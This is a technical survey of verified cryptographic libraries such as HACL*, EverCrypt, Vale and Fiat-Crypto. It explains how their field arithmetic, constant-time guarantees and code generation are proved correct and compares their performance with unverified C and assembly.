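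### The first proofs of real code

In 2014 Yu-Fang Chen and colleagues used an SMT solver and Rocq together to verify part of a highly optimized Curve25519 implementation written in qhasm, a language close to assembly. They verified one step of the Montgomery ladder, the loop that multiplies a curve point by a secret number, but not the whole loop or the conversion between points and bytes.

Andrew Appel adapted OpenSSL's C code for SHA-256 and proved the adapted version correct in Rocq. According to Zinzindohoué and colleagues, Appel wrote the proof's roughly 9,000 lines by hand, and the proof did not address timing leaks. Lennart Beringer and colleagues then did the same for OpenSSL's HMAC, which builds a message authentication code from a hash function, and also proved the construction secure.

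Zinzindohoué, Bartzia and Bhargavan (2016) pointed out that a proof about assembly has to start from scratch for each new curve, or even for a new way of splitting numbers into limbs. In *A Verified Extensible Library of Elliptic Curves*, they presented a library written in F* in which Curve25519, P-256 and Curve448 share most of their code and proofs. Adding another curve takes about 600 lines, compared with 5,800 for the whole library. But the library ran through OCaml, a functional language that stores integers and arrays indirectly. One multiplication on Curve25519 took 20 milliseconds, compared with 0.18 milliseconds for C code using the same algorithm. They also warned that the compiled program might lose the source code's protection against timing leaks.

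### From F* to C

HACL* keeps its specifications and proofs in F* but produces C programs. The programmer first writes a specification from the published standard in pure F*, the part of the language where functions have no side effects and always terminate. They then write a fast version in Low*, a subset of F* that closely resembles C, usually basing it on existing code. The Curve25519 code, for instance, follows donna_c64, a widely used C program by Adam Langley.

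*Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F∗* (Protzenko, Zinzindohoué and colleagues, 2017) describes what Low* allows. Code can use fixed-width integers, arrays and simple records, but it cannot use lists or other recursive data types, pass functions around as values, or allocate heap memory implicitly. These limits apply only to code that will run, so specifications and proofs can still use all of F*. Low* also leaves out some C features that are hard to reason about, such as casts between pointers and integers. HACL* also requires all temporary data to be kept on the stack, where memory is freed as soon as a function returns.

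The type of each Low* function states what must be true when the function is called and what will be true when it returns. F* generates a logical formula that, if proved, guarantees the code meets this specification, and passes it to Z3. If Z3 proves the formula, F* accepts the function. If Z3 fails, the code may be wrong, or it may be right and Z3 may need a hint, such as a lemma or a statement of what holds halfway through. Programmers can spend a lot of time finding out which. In the 2016 curve library, Z3 was sometimes very sensitive to small changes in the code, and checking big-number multiplication took 57 minutes.

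A tool called KreMLin, since renamed KaRaMeL, then deletes the specifications and proofs and translates the rest into C. In the core function of ChaCha20, every line of Low* that remains has one matching line of C. This lets security engineers who have never seen F* review the output. The SHA-256 code in F* is split into many small functions to keep each proof simple, and KreMLin merges several of them into a single compact C function.

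In their paper on Low*, Protzenko and colleagues proved by hand that this translation preserves a program's results and the sequence of branches and memory addresses that an attacker might observe. The proof covers a formal model of Low* and Clight, a subset of C. KreMLin itself is an OCaml program that follows the model, and the team had not verified it.

The last step is to compile the C code with either an ordinary compiler or CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the C. CompCert performs only optimizations that have been proved correct, and its 2017 version lacked the 128-bit integers that HACL* uses to multiply limbs. On the same Intel machine, a Curve25519 key exchange took 154,580 processor cycles with GCC and 980,692 with CompCert. SHA-256, which doesn't need 128-bit integers, took about twice as long with CompCert as with GCC. Zinzindohoué and colleagues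 expected that users who cared about speed would choose GCC or Clang and trust a compiler without such a proof.

### Poly1305 in full

Poly1305 computes a tag from a message and a 32-byte key that is used only once. It splits the key into two numbers, r and s, and turns each 16-byte block of the message into a number m_i. Starting from a = 0, it does this for every block:

    a = (a + m_i) · r   modulo 2^130 − 5

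After the last block, the tag is a + s modulo 2^128. Nearly all the time goes into the addition and multiplication in the loop. The specification of that arithmetic in HACL* has six lines, shown here with the F* notation simplified:

    prime      = 2^130 − 5
    felem      = the integers e with 0 ≤ e < prime
    zero       = 0
    one        = 1
    fadd e1 e2 = (e1 + e2) % prime
    fmul e1 e2 = (e1 * e2) % prime

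The second line defines a type, so F* also checks that zero, one and every result of fadd and fmul lie in the right range.

HACL* splits a 130-bit number into limbs of 44, 44 and 42 bits and stores each in a 64-bit word. This leaves at least 20 spare bits per word, enough to add up about a million such numbers before any word overflows, so the code can add limb by limb without carrying. If the number instead filled the first two words and left two bits for the third, nearly every addition would overflow a word, and the code would have to carry immediately. It couldn't save time by skipping zero carries, because its running time would then depend on secret data.

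The theorem that this addition matches fadd holds only if the arrays a and b do not overlap in memory and every sum of two limbs fits in 64 bits. If a began at the second word of b, for instance, the first addition would change b1 before the code read it. If a0 + b0 reached 2^64, the processor would drop the top bit and the result would be wrong.

The proof itself is short. Write A and B for the numbers that the limbs of a and b stand for, before any reduction. Adding the limbs separately gives

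    (a0 + b0) + 2^44·(a1 + b1) + 2^88·(a2 + b2) = A + B

The specification reduces A and B first, then adds them and reduces again, which gives the same remainder as reducing A + B once.

Showing that the limbs are always small enough is harder, because it has to be proved for every function that calls the addition. In *Building a Formally Verified High-Performance Multi-Platform Cryptographic Library in F∗*, Polubelova (2022) works out the limits for a later version of Poly1305, which uses five limbs of 26 bits. Let M = 2^26 − 1, the largest number that 26 bits can hold. The limbs of r, a and each message block are at most M, except for a1, which may be as large as 2M. After the code adds a message block to a, the limits on the limbs of a are 2M, 3M, 2M, 2M and 2M.

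Next comes the multiplication by r, which works like multiplication at school, with every limb of one number times every limb of the other. The limb r4 counts multiples of 2^104 and a1 counts multiples of 2^26, so their product counts multiples of 2^130. Since 2^130 leaves remainder 5 modulo the prime, the code can multiply r4·a1 by 5 and add it to the lowest limb of the result. Three other products wrap around in the same way, which gives

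    c0 = r0·a0 + 5·(r4·a1 + r3·a2 + r2·a3 + r1·a4)
       ≤ (2 + 5·(3 + 2 + 2 + 2)) · M²  =  47 · M²

M² is just under 2^52, so a 64-bit word can hold 4,096 times M². The limits for the other four limbs are 35, 27, 19 and 11 times M², so no limb comes close to overflowing.

The result now has to shrink again. The code keeps the lowest 26 bits of c0, adds the rest to c1, and repeats this for each limb up to the top. The carry out of the top limb counts multiples of 2^130, so the code multiplies it by 5 and adds it to the lowest limb. It then carries once more from the lowest limb to the second, and stops. The second limb may now be larger than M, but not larger than 2M, and the others are at most M. These are the limits that a had at the start, so the loop can take the next block, and the argument holds for a message of any length.

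A full cleanup would need another round of carries, which the code leaves until after the last block. Programmers routinely take shortcuts like this in fast cryptographic code, usually relying on an informal argument. In March 2016, developers reported two separate bugs in OpenSSL's Poly1305 that gave wrong results. In HACL*, if a programmer skips a carry that the code needs, F* rejects the proof.

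Through the proofs, Zinzindohoué and colleagues also found that donna_c64 performed an unnecessary carry step in every multiplication and squaring. Removing these steps saved about 3,400 cycles per key exchange and made their Curve25519 code about 2.2% faster than the program it was based on. In 2014, Langley had found that donna_c64 was missing a reduction just before it converted its result to bytes. The HACL* specification requires the converted number to be smaller than 2^255 − 19, so code with that bug would fail verification. Langley looked into formal verification after finding the bug, but gave up when he couldn't prove even modular addition with the tools available.

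Only the reduction step depends on the prime, so the HACL* team proved addition, multiplication and the other operations correct once, for any number of limbs of any size, provided the limbs have enough spare room. KreMLin then fills in the constants and produces separate C code for each algorithm. Poly1305, Curve25519 and the signature scheme Ed25519 share more than half of their field arithmetic, and the C is as fast as code written specially for each one.

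### Integers that the code may not look at

F* enforces secret independence through its type system. HACL* uses ordinary integers for public values such as lengths and loop counters, and secret integers for everything else. The secret integer type is abstract, so code can handle these values only through a short list of operations. The list includes addition, multiplication and bitwise logic, but not division or remainder, whose running time depends on the inputs on most processors. Code can turn a public integer into a secret one, but not the reverse. Proofs can refer to the actual value of a secret, which is harmless because KreMLin deletes the proofs.

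Comparisons need a workaround, because code that learns whether two secrets are equal could branch on the answer. HACL* therefore provides an equality test that returns another secret integer, with all bits set to 1 if the inputs are equal and to 0 if they are not. The programmer can use this as a mask:

    result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)

This picks x or y without a branch. The Montgomery ladder needs something similar because at each step it must swap two points or leave them alone, depending on one bit of the secret key. With a mask, the processor runs the same instructions in both cases.

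The theorem behind this is that if a program uses secret integers and F* accepts it, an attacker who sees the direction of every branch and the address of every memory access cannot tell apart two runs that differ only in their secrets.

This leaves some gaps besides physical leaks such as power consumption. On some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors, multiplication takes a variable amount of time, and Polubelova still listed this as future work in 2022. HACL* always treats array lengths and positions as public, so it could not handle the usual software version of AES, which uses secret values as positions in a table. The compiler can also undo the protection, as it can for any C code. Barbosa and colleagues note that researchers have built a version of CompCert that provably preserves secret independence, but the code it produces runs more slowly than code from GCC or Clang.

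### How the 2017 library performed

The first release had about 7,000 lines of C. It offered every function in NaCl, a small and deliberately simple cryptographic interface, so an application that used NaCl could switch to it directly. The table below shows Zinzindohoué and colleagues' line counts for some of its parts. Code and proofs share a column because they are hard to separate in F*.

| Part | Specification | Low* code and proofs | Resulting C |
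|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20 | 70 | 691 | 243 |
| SHA-512 | 120 | 737 | 357 |
| Poly1305 | 45 | 3,208 | 451 |
| Curve25519 | 73 | 1,901 | 798 |
| Ed25519 | 148 | 7,219 | 2,479 |
| Shared arithmetic (two libraries) | – | 5,357 | – |
| Whole library | 801 | 22,926 | 7,225 |

Ciphers and hash functions mostly manipulate bits as the standard prescribes, so their proofs are short. Algorithms that compute with large numbers need many more lines of proof, and Curve25519 would need even more without the shared libraries. Checking everything took about two and a half hours on a workstation.

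The team compared the library's speed with C code from OpenSSL, Libsodium (a fast and popular version of NaCl) and TweetNaCl (a version of NaCl that fits into 700 lines). They also measured OpenSSL's hand-written assembly. The figures are processor cycles per byte on a 64-bit Intel machine, except for Curve25519, where they are cycles per key exchange.

| Algorithm | HACL* | Libsodium C | TweetNaCl | OpenSSL C | OpenSSL assembly |
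|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 13.43 | 12.00 | – | 16.11 | 7.77 |
| ChaCha20 | 6.37 | 6.96 | – | 7.84 | 1.24 |
| Poly1305 | 2.19 | 2.48 | 32.65 | 2.16 | 0.67 |
| Curve25519 | 154,580 | 162,184 | 2,108,716 | 358,764 | – |
| Ed25519 signing | 63.80 | 24.88 | 286.25 | – | – |

For most algorithms, the verified code was no slower than ordinary C. Ed25519 was the main exception. Fast versions look up multiples of a fixed curve point in a stored table, but the team had no proof that such lookups keep the key secret, so it left the table out. The code was also slow on 32-bit processors, which have to build 128-bit arithmetic from much smaller operations. On a Raspberry Pi with a 32-bit operating system, HACL*'s Curve25519 took almost three times as long as Libsodium's.

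OpenSSL's assembly, however, was about three times as fast as HACL* for Poly1305 and five times as fast for ChaCha20. Large websites encrypt so much data that few would give up that much speed for a proof. HACL* also had no AES, even though a Mozilla study that the EverCrypt team cites found AES-GCM in 91% of secure web traffic.

### Vale and EverCrypt: proofs about assembly

Vale is a language for writing assembly together with its proof. The programmer writes the instructions and states the conditions that must hold before and after each procedure, much as in Low*. F* then checks that the instructions meet these conditions, using a formal model of how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. A separate analysis, itself proven correct, tracks secrets and confirms that they never affect a branch or a memory address. A simple printer writes out the assembly, so no compiler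 can introduce errors, but the proof still depends on the processor model being correct.

EverCrypt (2019) combined Vale's assembly with a reworked HACL*. Protzenko and colleagues explain in the EverCrypt paper why this was difficult. Low* treats memory as a collection of separate arrays, while Vale treats it as one long row of bytes. A C function has named arguments, but assembly code expects them in particular registers, which differ between Windows and Linux. The team wrote a general model of what happens when Low* code calls Vale code. The central definition is 17 lines long and depends on about 1,600 lines of supporting definitions, which people have to trust. The team used the model to prove that 31 different calls are safe.

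Some of these proofs concern the processor. The fast multiplication code crashes on older Intel-compatible chips because it uses instructions that only newer ones have. Its type therefore requires the chip to support those instructions, and F* rejects any call to the code unless the program has already checked for them. On chips without them, EverCrypt uses a portable C version if it has one.

For AES-GCM, the EverCrypt team ported OpenSSL's assembly instead of designing its own. Vale's earlier version had been six times slower. OpenSSL's main loop has more than 250 instructions and interleaves encryption with computing the authentication tag to keep the processor busy. In 2013, an attempt to speed up this code introduced a subtle mistake that would have let attackers forge messages. The mistake passed the standard tests, but somebody caught it before release. The EverCrypt team first ported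 encryption and authentication separately and proved each correct, then merged the two programs and their proofs by hand. The result matched OpenSSL's speed, at less than one cycle per byte for long messages. Because this code uses the processor's built-in AES instructions, it avoids the table lookups that depend on secret data, which had kept AES out of HACL*.

EverCrypt has two versions of Curve25519. The portable one uses five limbs of 51 bits, which leaves spare bits in each word so that carries can be delayed. The other uses four full 64-bit limbs and assembly, following a 2017 design by Oliveira and colleagues. Full limbs need fewer multiplications, but every addition can produce a carry. Recent Intel chips can track two carries at once, which makes this approach practical. Oliveira and colleagues' original program was the fastest published, but Jason Donenfeld and others found several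 critical bugs in it when they tested it against the verified code from HACL* and Fiat-Crypto. EverCrypt's version came with a proof and was about 1% faster than the corrected original. The two EverCrypt versions share all the code built on the field arithmetic, since the C and the assembly satisfy the same specification.

For their 2019 survey, Barbosa and colleagues measured how much faster eight programs were than donna64, the unverified C program that HACL* had started from. They ran the programs on a laptop with an Intel i7 processor and based each figure on the median of 5,000 runs.

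| Program | Language | Verified with | Faster than donna64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EverCrypt | C and assembly | F*, Vale | 25.9% |
| Oliveira and colleagues | assembly | – | 25.8% |
| sandy2x | assembly | – | 11.2% |
| HACL* | C | F* | 8.7% |
| Jasmin | assembly | Jasmin | 7.9% |
| amd64 | assembly | Rocq, SMT solver | 6.1% |
| Fiat-Crypto | C | Fiat-Crypto | 5.4% |
| donna64 | C | – | 0% |

The difference between the top two is too small to matter, but a verified program had caught up with the fastest unverified one. Barbosa and colleagues concluded that it is now possible in principle to verify the fastest code available, though this takes more effort, which for assembly must be repeated for every type of processor.

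The proofs in the third column differ widely in what they cover. The EverCrypt and HACL* proofs cover the entire function, from input bytes to output bytes. The amd64 program is the one from 2014, and its proof covers a single step of the ladder. Fiat-Crypto's proofs cover the field arithmetic. According to the EverCrypt paper, the early work with Jasmin, another language for verified assembly, covered memory safety and side channels but not yet functional correctness.

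### Vector code from a single source

Vale's proofs have to be redone for each processor, and in 2019 EverCrypt's assembly covered only 64-bit Intel and AMD chips. But much of assembly's advantage comes from vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, and C programs can use those too.

The 2017 HACL* library included a vectorized version of ChaCha20. The cipher works on a four-by-four grid of 32-bit numbers and repeatedly applies the same steps to each column. If each row is stored in a 128-bit vector, four vector operations can do the work of sixteen ordinary ones. The vector program no longer resembles the published standard, so the team wrote a second specification in terms of vectors, proved that it computes the same function as the first, and then proved the code correct against it. Vectorizing cut ChaCha20's time from 6.37 to 2.87 cycles per byte. People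 still have to trust a short piece of C that connects the vector operations in F* to the processor's instructions.

Polubelova describes how she and her colleagues extended this in 2020 by writing each algorithm once, for vectors of unspecified width. F* then produced separate versions for 128-, 256- and 512-bit vectors on Intel and ARM chips. They did this for ChaCha20, Poly1305, the SHA-2 hash functions and the newer Blake2 family.

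Poly1305 looks unsuitable at first, because each round of its loop needs the result of the one before. But the final value is a polynomial in r, and its terms can be regrouped. For eight blocks and four lanes, it is

    (m1·r^4 + m5)·r^4 + (m2·r^4 + m6)·r^3 + (m3·r^4 + m7)·r^2 + (m4·r^4 + m8)·r

The four brackets don't depend on each other, so the processor can compute them in parallel and combine the results at the end. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, the new code came within 3 to 5% of the fastest hand-written assembly.

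## How does Fiat-Crypto generate code that is correct by construction?

HACL* shares much of its field arithmetic between algorithms, but for each new prime a programmer still has to choose the limbs, write the fast reduction and prove that nothing overflows. Fiat-Crypto automates this work. Given a prime and a word size, it generates C code with a proof that the code adds and multiplies correctly modulo that prime.

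### One algorithm, many programs

Fast code for Curve25519 usually splits each number into five limbs on a 64-bit processor and ten on a 32-bit one, where the limbs alternate between 26 and 25 bits. P-256 needs another layout. Experts used to write a separate program for each case, and each program needed its own proof.

The verification work grows quickly with the size of the prime, because multiplying two numbers of n limbs takes n² small multiplications. In their 2014 proofs about Curve25519 code, Chen and colleagues annotated programs with assertions, statements about the variables that a solver can check. Multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 needed 27 times as many assertions as multiplication modulo 2^127 − 1. Erbsen and colleagues point out that both programs use the same simple algorithm, so a single argument should cover both.

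Long, repetitive code is also easy to get wrong. One fast program for Ed25519 signatures contained 16,184 handwritten lines, and one of them added a carry to r1 instead of r2. Erbsen and colleagues collected 26 bugs in optimized cryptographic code, and most involved splitting large numbers into words.

### Numbers as lists of weights and digits

Fiat-Crypto's general algorithm represents a number as a list of (weight, digit) pairs rather than as limbs of a particular size. The number is the sum of each weight times its digit. For example, 95 could be [(10, 9), (1, 5)] or [(16, 5), (1, 15)]. The weights are fixed when the code is generated, but the digits are unknown until it runs.

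To add two numbers, the algorithm joins their lists. To multiply them, it combines every pair in one list with every pair in the other:

    (v, x) times (w, y)  =  (v·w, x·y)

The proof that this is correct takes a few lines of Rocq, since it needs little more than the distributive law.

The product then has to shrink. Suppose the prime is s − c, where s is a power of two and c is small. Any number can be split as a + s·b, and

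    a + s·b  =  a + c·b + (s − c)·b

The last term is a multiple of the prime, so dropping it does not change the remainder. The algorithm finds every pair whose weight is a multiple of s, divides the weight by s, and multiplies the pair by c. This division affects only weights, so the program performs no division when it runs.

Finally, the algorithm assigns each pair to the highest limb whose weight divides the pair's weight, and multiplies the digit by the remaining factor. Erbsen and colleagues proved all these steps correct once, for any suitable prime and layout.

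### Multiplication modulo 2^127 − 1

In this example s is 2^127 and c is 1. A number x has three limbs of 43, 42 and 42 bits:

    x = x0 + 2^43·x1 + 2^85·x2

Multiplying x by a number y with the same layout gives nine partial products.

| Partial products | Weight | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| x0·y0 | 1 | limb 0 |
| x0·y1, x1·y0 | 2^43 | limb 1 |
| x0·y2, x2·y0 | 2^85 | limb 2 |
| x1·y1 | 2^86 = 2·2^85 | limb 2, doubled |
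| x1·y2, x2·y1 | 2^128 = 2·2^127, which folds back to 2 | limb 0, doubled |
| x2·y2 | 2^170 = 2^43·2^127, which folds back to 2^43 | limb 1 |

The doubling of x1·y1 comes from the uneven limbs. Limb 1 starts at bit 43, so the product of two such limbs starts at bit 86, but limb 2 starts at bit 85. The products with weight 2^128 are also one bit past a boundary. Since 2^127 leaves remainder 1 modulo the prime, 2^128 leaves remainder 2. The three limbs of the result are therefore

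    z0 = x0·y0 + 2·x1·y2 + 2·x2·y1
    z1 = x0·y1 + x1·y0 + x2·y2
    z2 = x0·y2 + 2·x1·y1 + x2·y0

This is fast because the limb widths add up to 127 bits (43 + 42 + 42), so everything that has to fold back is already in separate partial products. With two full 64-bit limbs, bit 127 would fall inside a limb, and the code would have to shift and mask to extract the upper part.

These sums are too large for 64 bits. If x0 and y0 are below 2^43 and the other limbs are below 2^42, then

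    z0 < 2^86 + 2^85 + 2^85 = 2^87

z0 and the other two limbs are all below 2^87, so each fits in a 128-bit variable with at least 41 bits to spare. The code then carries from limb to limb, as in Poly1305, until all three are small again.

### From the algorithm to C

A program that built and searched lists for every multiplication would be far too slow. But once someone has fixed the prime and the limbs, Rocq can do the list operations in advance, a technique called partial evaluation. Adding [a1, a2, a3] to [b1, b2, b3], for example, reduces to this:

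    n1 = a1 + b1
    n2 = a2 + b2
    n3 = a3 + b3

The resulting code is a sequence of additions, multiplications and shifts, much like the code an expert would write. It has no loops or branches, and the lists and weights no longer appear in it.

Up to this point, the proof treats all the variables as integers of unlimited size. The tool then uses the range the user gives for each input to calculate the range of each intermediate result, and picks the smallest machine word that can hold that result. If a1 and b1 are each at most 2^31, their sum can reach 2^32, which is one more than a 32-bit word can hold, so n1 gets 64 bits. If a2 is at most 2^31 and b2 is at most 2^30, n2 fits in 32 bits.

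Tracking ranges alone sometimes gives bounds that are too loose. Karatsuba's method, which saves multiplications at the cost of extra additions, computes expressions such as (a + b)(c + d) − ac. For positive inputs this is never negative, because it equals ad + bc + bd. But a tool that uses only the ranges of (a + b)(c + d) and ac can't rule out a negative result, because it must allow for the first being small while the second is large. Fiat-Crypto therefore lets the programmer write both forms. It proves them equal, uses the second to find the range, and keeps the first in the code.

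A short program then prints the result as C, in which each operation corresponds closely to a processor instruction. According to Erbsen and colleagues, the tool could also print Go and Rust by 2020.

### Why P-256 needs a different method

Folding works well only if c is small. For 2^255 − 19, c is 19, and folding the upper half of a 510-bit product leaves about 260 bits. For P-256,

    c = 2^224 − 2^192 − 2^96 + 1

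With this c, folding the upper half of a 512-bit product leaves about 480 bits, so the code would have to fold repeatedly. The negative terms in c could also make some limbs negative.

For such primes Fiat-Crypto uses Montgomery reduction, which removes digits from the low end of a number instead of the high end. It is easiest to see in decimal. Take 1234 modulo 79. Adding a multiple of 79 does not change the remainder, so add the multiple that turns the last digit into a zero:

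    1234 + 4·79 = 1550,   drop the zero:  155
     155 + 5·79 =  550,   drop the zero:   55

Dropping a zero divides by 10, so 55 is 1234 divided by 100, modulo 79. Indeed, 100·55 and 1234 both leave remainder 49.

The unwanted division by 100 becomes useful when the program stores every number a as a·R modulo the prime, where R is the divisor. Multiplying two stored numbers gives a·b·R², and the reduction divides this by R, leaving a·b·R, which is the stored form of a·b. So the program has to convert numbers only at the start and end of a long computation.

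For P-256 on a 64-bit processor, R is 2^256 and each number has four full 64-bit limbs. Let a and b now be two stored numbers and m the prime. The code starts with S = 0 and repeats these steps for each limb a_i of a, from lowest to highest:

    S = S + a_i·b
    q = lowest limb of S
    S = S + q·m
    drop the lowest limb of S, which is now zero

In general, q is the lowest limb times a constant that depends on the prime. For P-256 that constant is 1, because the prime ends in 96 one-bits. It is also 1 in the decimal example, because 79 ends in 9.

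Interleaving multiplication and reduction keeps S small, but the proof has to show how small. The right claim is that S is always below m + b after each round. Write r for 2^64. If S is at most m + b − 1 before a round, and a_i and q are at most r − 1, then before the last step S is at most

    (m + b − 1) + (r − 1)·b + (r − 1)·m  =  r·(m + b) − 1

Dropping a limb divides by r, so S is again below m + b. Since b is below m, the final S is below 2m, and subtracting m at most once brings it below m. The code uses a mask instead of a branch to choose whether to subtract. The Rocq proof of the bound takes 15 lines, though Erbsen and colleagues say this understates the thought that went into finding the right claim.

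Fiat-Crypto treats each carry and the upper word of each product as another digit with its own weight, so most of the list algorithm still applies to full limbs.

### How fast is the generated code?

Erbsen and colleagues measured how many cycles an Intel processor took to multiply a Curve25519 point by a secret number. The figure for Oliveira and colleagues' assembly comes from the 2020 version of their paper.

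| Program | Language | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | assembly | 121,444 |
| amd64-64 | assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat-Crypto | C | 152,195 |
| sandy2x | assembly | 154,313 |
| HACL* | C | 154,982 |
| donna64 | C | 168,502 |

The gap between Fiat-Crypto and HACL* is too small to matter, and Barbosa and colleagues' measurements on another machine put HACL* slightly ahead.

Fiat-Crypto's basic version took 174,637 cycles, more than donna64. It computed 19·(a·b), where a·b already fills two words. The faster version computes (19·a)·b, where 19·a still fits in one word. The team first applied this change only to 2^255 − 19 and proved that it didn't change the result, then later built it into the general algorithm.

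The P-256 code compared less well with assembly. Adding two points took 1,143 cycles with Intel's compiler and 1,828 with GCC. OpenSSL's handwritten C took 1,151 at best, but its assembly took about 550 on processors with newer carry instructions and about 650 on others. C compilers handle long chains of carries badly, and slightly rewriting the same computation could make it much faster with one compiler and slower with another.

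To test the method beyond the few primes they had studied closely, the team collected 80 primes from the archives of a mailing list on elliptic curves. A script of fewer than 300 lines chose the limbs and the order of carries. The team compared the resulting code with GMP, a widely used library for large numbers. The table shows some results on a 64-bit Intel processor, in seconds for 1,000 runs of a Montgomery ladder.

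| Prime | Fiat-Crypto, folding | Fiat-Crypto, Montgomery | GMP, constant-time | GMP, variable-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^127 − 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 2^255 − 19 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| P-256's prime | – | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| P-384's prime | – | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 2^448 − 2^224 − 1 | 0.12 | – | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 2^521 − 1 | 0.18 | – | 1.40 | 0.81 |

In all the tests, including those on a 32-bit phone, the generated code was between 1.25 and 10 times as fast as GMP, even when the GMP code could leak secrets through timing. Because GMP is a general-purpose library, this shows the value of specializing code for each prime. It doesn't show that the generator would beat an expert on all 80 primes.

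A dash means the tool produced no code, either because the method did not suit the prime or because Rocq ran out of time or memory. For two primes of more than 500 bits, neither method produced 64-bit code. Successful runs took from tens of seconds to a whole night.

### What people still have to trust

People have to trust Rocq, the C printer and the C toolchain, and trust that the theorem states what they want. They do not have to trust the range analysis or the steps that simplify the code, because the team proved these correct in Rocq. The proof also does not depend on an SMT solver such as Z3.

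The compiler is a weak point. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because GCC 7.1.1 had compiled it incorrectly. Clang 4.0 crashed on the same code.

Users can introduce further risks by editing the generated code. BoringSSL's engineers change some of the 64-bit C by hand to use each platform's own add-with-carry instructions. The original proof does not cover these changes. A note in the code marks each one, according to *Fiat Cryptography*, BoringSSL's guide to the generated files.

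### A faster generator

The first version of Fiat-Crypto was slow partly because it relied on Rocq's general-purpose evaluator. To get usable output, the team had to write its algorithms in continuation-passing style, where a function passes its result to another function instead of returning it. This made the proofs so awkward that at one point the library contained two versions of most algorithms, one for generating code and one for reasoning about it.

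Gross, Erbsen and colleagues replaced this part in *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine* (2022). A developer now proves simple equations in Rocq, such as n + 0 = n, and a single command combines them into a fast simplifier with its own proof of correctness. Some equations hold only under a condition. For instance, adding 0 to n with a carry gives n and no carry only if n fits in a 64-bit word, so the engine applies this rule only where the range analysis shows that n fits.

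The engine also has to avoid copying an expression every time the code uses its value. When Gross and colleagues turned this precaution off in the old generator, the P-256 job, which otherwise took about 15 seconds, ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes.

The new generator was 10 to 1,000 times as fast as the old one, and developers could write the algorithms in an ordinary style again. Gross and colleagues say that the old version had timed out on P-384, although the 2019 benchmarks include 64-bit code for that prime. By proving new equations, developers could also add features such as a marker that stops C compilers from inserting jumps into code that should run in constant time.

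The generator can run as a separate OCaml program, so users no longer have to install Rocq. It runs about ten times as fast this way as inside Rocq, but users also have to trust the translation to OCaml and the OCaml compiler.

### CryptOpt searches for faster assembly

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, June 2023) presented a way to bypass the C compiler. The tool takes the straight-line program that Fiat-Crypto would otherwise print as C and writes assembly for it, making more or less arbitrary choices at first. It then makes a random change, either moving an operation to another valid position or replacing an instruction with an equivalent one. It runs both versions on the actual processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower.

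Each search tries 200,000 changes. It first tries 1,000 on each of 20 programs, then continues with the fastest. CryptOpt needs no model of how the processor works, so it can adapt to a new chip by running on it.

A separate program checks the search's output, so nobody has to trust the search. The checker goes through the original program and the assembly, recording each value as a formula instead of a number. It simplifies the formulas, for example by putting the terms of a sum in a standard order, and stores those it can show to be equal as a single item. If both programs end with the same items as their outputs, they compute the same function. The team proved in Rocq that the checker never accepts assembly that computes a different function, though it may reject correct assembly. Checking a multiplication took 0.29 seconds for Curve25519 and about one second for P-256.

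Kuepper and colleagues tested multiplication and squaring for nine primes on ten processors. On average, CryptOpt's code was 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. The gain was largest where compilers handle carries poorly. CryptOpt's code was 2.61 times as fast as GCC's for P-256 multiplication, but only 1.16 times as fast for Curve25519. For multiplication modulo 2^521 − 1, its code was slightly slower than GCC's, perhaps because the program is so long that the effect of a single small change is too small to measure.

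CryptOpt also came close to the best handwritten assembly. In a benchmark of four Curve25519 point multiplications, OpenSSL's fastest version averaged 455,000 cycles, compared with 461,000 when its field operations were replaced with CryptOpt's. HACL*'s assembly took 452,000. On the three newest Intel chips in the test, the versions with CryptOpt's code were the fastest.

Using this assembly means trusting a formal description of the processor's instructions instead of the C compiler. BoringSSL includes some of this assembly, which its engineers edited so that debugging tools can trace function calls. They then reran the checker on the edited files.

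*CRYPTONITE* (2025) describes a tool that uses verified rewriting to turn Fiat-Crypto's straight-line C back into loops and arrays, so that a hardware compiler can produce compact accelerators from the result.

### Bedrock2 and the code around the arithmetic

Elliptic-curve code adds points, and each addition takes several field operations. The textbook formulas use division, which is very slow modulo a large prime. Fast code therefore stores a point as three numbers X, Y and Z that stand for the coordinates (X/Z², Y/Z³), and postpones the division until the end. Someone has to prove that the formulas for this representation give the same points as the textbook ones.

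For years BoringSSL's point addition was handwritten C. According to a comment still in Debian's *p256.c*, developers had copied the formulas into Rocq and proved them equivalent to the textbook ones. But those proofs did not cover timing or inputs and outputs that overlap in memory.

BoringSSL now has versions of P-256 point addition and doubling written in Bedrock2, a small C-like language inside Rocq. Developers can prove a Bedrock2 program correct, including its use of memory, and then translate it to C. The translated code calls field operations from Fiat-Crypto or CryptOpt. It also needs a few supporting functions, which BoringSSL keeps in a file with "unverified" in its name.

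A proof can cover much more of a small system. Erbsen, Philipoom and Jamner (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, verified a server that runs without an operating system. Their specification connects the server's machine code and network packets to the mathematics of elliptic curves.

### Fiat-Crypto or HACL*?

Fiat-Crypto makes it easy to add a prime or a type of processor. In 2019 it produced what Erbsen and colleagues call the first verified high-performance code for P-256, as the earlier F* curve library was far too slow to qualify. HACL* has since gained its own P-256 code. *NIST Curve P-256*, part of the documentation for the Rust library libcrux, describes that code as verified for memory safety, correctness and secret independence. With HACL*, however, people have to write the fast code for such a curve and prove it correct, while a Fiat-Crypto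 user can often just change the parameters. Someone who invents a new way to multiply still has to prove it correct in either system.

HACL* is better suited to verifying complete functions, including loops and the conversion between numbers and bytes. Hashes and ciphers such as SHA-256 and ChaCha20 do no arithmetic modulo a large prime, so Fiat-Crypto's generator doesn't help with them. The secret integers in HACL* also protect the whole function against timing leaks, while Fiat-Crypto's automatic guarantee covers only straight-line code. Erbsen and colleagues also proved higher-level curve code correct, but relied on programmers to follow the constant-time rules in it.

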